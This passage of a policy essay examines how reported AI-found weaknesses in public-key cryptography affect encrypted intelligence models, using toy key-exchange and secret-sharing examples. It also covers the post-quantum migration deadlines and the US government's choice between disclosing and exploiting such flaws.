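The NSA denied on December 8 that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on encryption (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial doesn't contradict the Axios report, because an agency could ask for a pause in one small field and still believe that it wasn't slowing AI as a whole.

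Officials had good reason to worry about theft, because a written description of an attack is far easier to steal than the model that found it. At the limit of 10 gigabytes a day in the earlier example, a large model takes 200 days to copy, while a 500-kilobyte paper takes about four seconds. A thief who took the whole model could use it to find the attack again and then to look for others.

### Which protections the discoveries affect

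The methods that hide analytic tools depend on several kinds of mathematics, so one discovery can't break them all. The public facts up to December 8, 2026 support the following judgements:

| Protection | What it depends on | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights under AES | A symmetric cipher | No known attack on full AES |
| Model keys sent by older public-key methods | Elliptic curves or factoring | Probably the area of concern, but nobody has officially named a method |
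| Attestations and software signatures | Often elliptic curves or RSA | Same uncertainty |
| Private search with Paillier | Factoring | Impossible to judge from public facts |
| Homomorphic encryption with BFV or CKKS | Structured lattices | No practical attack, but less long-term confidence |
| Secret shares held by separate servers | Random numbers and servers that don't collude | Unaffected, though the links between servers may not be |

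The July attack doesn't threaten encrypted model weights stored on a disk. The undisclosed findings apparently don't concern AES either, because the government's remedy is a set of new standards that replace public-key methods and leave symmetric ciphers in place. A large quantum computer would weaken AES, but in theory it would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 32-byte key.

**Keys in transit.** An encrypted model is no safer than the method that delivers its key. If a protected chip sends the key server a public key for a weak method, an attacker can recover the model's key without breaking AES or attacking the chip.

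Protected chips usually sign their attestations with older public-key methods, so an attacker who could forge those signatures would have another way to attack the chips. In 2025, attackers needed an interposer and physical access to a server to steal a signing key. With a good enough mathematical attack, they could calculate the signing key from the public key instead.

In Paillier-based search, anyone who can split the public number n into its two primes can read the whole filter. RSA uses the same kind of number, so a faster way of factoring would break both. But an attack on elliptic curves wouldn't necessarily help with factoring, and an attack that exploited some other feature of RSA might not work on Paillier. An agency could use a longer n as a precaution, though a large quantum computer would still break it. Going from the 1,024 bits of Ostrovsky and Skeith's test to 3,072 would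 make each ciphertext three times as long, and searching the same amount of text would take about nine times as long with ordinary arithmetic.

Breaking a filter's encryption would reveal every entry at once. If the filter used a public dictionary, the opponent could then read off the keywords. The later design, which uses a hash function instead of a dictionary, would reveal less. Suppose 1,000 of its million positions contain an encrypted 1. About ten million of the ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers would land on those positions by chance, so the opponent couldn't reconstruct the list. But an opponent with 50 spies could check their 50 numbers. Each number would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by accident, so a match would almost certainly mean the agency was watching that spy.

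**Homomorphic encryption.** BFV and CKKS use structured lattices, as ML-KEM and ML-DSA do, so the November 30 papers bear on them more directly than the secret findings do. The papers don't give anyone a way to read an encrypted model. The review group's 302-digit figure concerns encryption in everyday use, and homomorphic encryption needs a separate calculation. ML-KEM works with numbers below 3,329, while a homomorphic scheme that performs many multiplications may need numbers hundreds of digits long to leave room for noise. Designers make up for the lost security by using much larger lattices, so a better attack could affect the two differently.

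The attack on HAWK matters less here. Although HAWK also uses a lattice, Anthropic says the symmetry is specific to that scheme.

**Shares and masks.** When three servers hold 5, −20 and 27 as shares of the number 12, no mathematical discovery would let anyone recover the 12 from one share. But the shares travel to the servers over encrypted links, and if that encryption failed, an eavesdropper who had recorded all three links could add the shares together. The masks in federated learning have a similar weakness if partners agree on them by an older public-key method. In the earlier example, partner A hid an update of 2 by adding masks of 7 and 4 and sending 13. Anyone who recovered the masks could subtract them and read the 2.

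### Copied now, read later

An opponent can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later if a working attack is found. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information "to decrypt once the capabilities become available". Storage is cheap, and the owner usually can't tell that the data has been copied.

A small example shows how this could expose a model. An agency's key server and a rented chip want to agree on a key over a line that an opponent is recording. Both sides use the public numbers 5 and 23:

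1. The key server picks a secret number, 7. It raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
2. The chip picks 10, does the same and sends 9.
3. The key server raises the 9 it received to the power 7, which leaves a remainder of 4.
4. The chip raises 17 to the power 10, which also leaves 4. Both now have the same key, and they use it to encrypt the model's AES key.

The opponent has recorded 17, 9, the encrypted AES key and the encrypted model. In practice, the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows an efficient way to work back from the equivalent of 17 to the equivalent of the secret 7 on an ordinary computer. If someone finds such a method in 2030, the opponent can use it on the old recording to recover 7, then raise 9 to the power 7 and get the remainder 4. The 4 decrypts the AES key, which decrypts the model. Elliptic-curve methods follow the same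 steps with points on a curve instead of remainders.

Switching to ML-KEM in 2027 protects later exchanges but not this recording. Changing the model's AES key doesn't help either, because the opponent already has a copy encrypted under the old key. The agency can only make the stolen tool less useful, for instance by replacing the model.

How much this matters depends on how long the tool has to stay secret. Suppose an agency takes two years to replace its old key exchange, and four years from now an opponent learns to read recordings of the traffic it protected. A drone model sent during the changeover is safe if it becomes obsolete within two years of being sent, but a model that has to stay secret for five years is exposed whenever in that period the agency sends it.

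Selectors and training data can stay sensitive much longer than the tool itself. The NSA's selectors for European aerospace companies, which German staff noticed in 2005, were still causing a scandal ten years later. A model trained on intercepted cables might reveal a tapped channel long after newer models have surpassed that model.

Signatures don't have this problem in the same form. A forger has to produce the fake signature while somebody still accepts it, so an agency that switches in time is safe. Valsorda therefore puts key exchange first, but thinks replacing signatures is now urgent too.

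### Changing the locks

Under the new standards, AES still encrypts a model's weights in the same way, and ML-KEM only has to deliver the 32-byte key. Some organisations calculate the final key from both an old key exchange and a new one, so an attacker has to break both. This is sensible while doubts remain about lattices as well as elliptic curves. An agency can also avoid public-key methods by sending the key by courier or loading it into a drone through a cable before take-off. These methods work for ten drones but are impractical for a thousand rented servers.

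Hardware is the hardest part to change. Some protected devices start by running code that nobody can alter, which checks the signature on everything loaded after it. If that code accepts only an old type of signature, the agency may have to replace the device. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA tells operators to identify equipment they can't update, and that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027.

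Reports differ on the deadline for the rest of the government. Otto says an executive order in June moved it from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin say agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must protect key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Their account is more detailed and may explain Otto's 2030 date. The dates may change, since NIST has said it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

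Soghoian warns that a rushed changeover will cost more and could take important systems down. The November outage of the NSA's internal network came during routine maintenance, and changing the encryption on such a network is a much bigger job. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the change a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. That seems right for most organisations, but an agency has more reason to hurry if it is still using a doubtful encryption method to send information that must stay secret for years.

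The phrase "immediate and widespread threat" also leaves open the possibility of a narrow one. If an attack cost $100 million per key, no criminal would use it on an ordinary website, but a state might pay that much for the key to a rival's best intelligence model.

### Using a weakness or revealing it

A government that learns of a weakness in encryption can use it to read other people's secrets or reveal it so that everyone can protect their own. It can't fully do both, because its targets will also see the warning and change their encryption.

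The NSA has long hoped to escape this choice by finding weaknesses that only it could exploit, which it calls NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director, gave the example of a weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit. If no opponent has the computers, the agency can keep the weakness secret without much risk to its own side.

In its 2022 study, the National Academies expected the American advantage in cryptography to shrink as foreign governments and academics caught up, and AI gives them another way to do so. Huge computers are a poor guarantee of that advantage now that private companies own so many of them. Specialist knowledge is also less scarce than it was, since a person with no expertise in lattices supervised the attack on HAWK at a cost of about $100,000.

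Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses without the other's help, although they did not say in their statement whether they found the same ones. Their separate discoveries make it more likely that others will find weaknesses too. Suppose five other groups each have an independent 20% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 67% within a year and 89% within two.

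The case for secrecy is still serious. Reading an enemy's messages can prevent an attack, and once that enemy changes its encryption, the source may be lost permanently. Publishing a complete method for breaking the encryption before people can switch to a replacement would also help criminals and hostile states. But a weakness in a worldwide standard exposes an agency's own tools along with its targets' messages. The more the agency relies on encryption to protect its models on other people's computers, the more it risks by keeping such a weakness secret.

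The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh the intelligence value of a flaw against the harm of leaving it unfixed. Soghoian argues that the process leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. It got public attention in 2014 after Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it, which the agency denied.

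Nobody without access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the companies found. Soghoian points out that if it did, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed changeover. Edward Snowden's leaks don't help answer the question because they revealed much about the agency's hacking but very little about its codebreaking.

In December the government revealed that weaknesses existed but not what they were. This gave defenders a reason to act without showing anyone how to exploit the weaknesses. But it also told every rival laboratory that there was something to find, and within hours Valsorda published a plausible guess about where to look. Meanwhile, most people responsible for protecting systems couldn't tell which ones to fix first. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret.

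The request for a pause has a similar weakness. It may leave fewer dangerous papers for a spy to steal from American companies, but it doesn't bind laboratories elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI make this argument in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. They have an interest in continuing their research, but the argument holds as long as foreign laboratories can do the same work. The government would do better to use its influence to insist on tight security for the findings while the research continues, and to set a date for publishing them once the most important systems have switched.

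Soghoian wants people from outside the national security establishment to have a say in such decisions. A sensible start would be to extend the disclosure process to mathematical attacks, whether an NSA mathematician or a company's model finds them. NIST should have a strong say in that process because it has to tell everyone else which encryption to trust.
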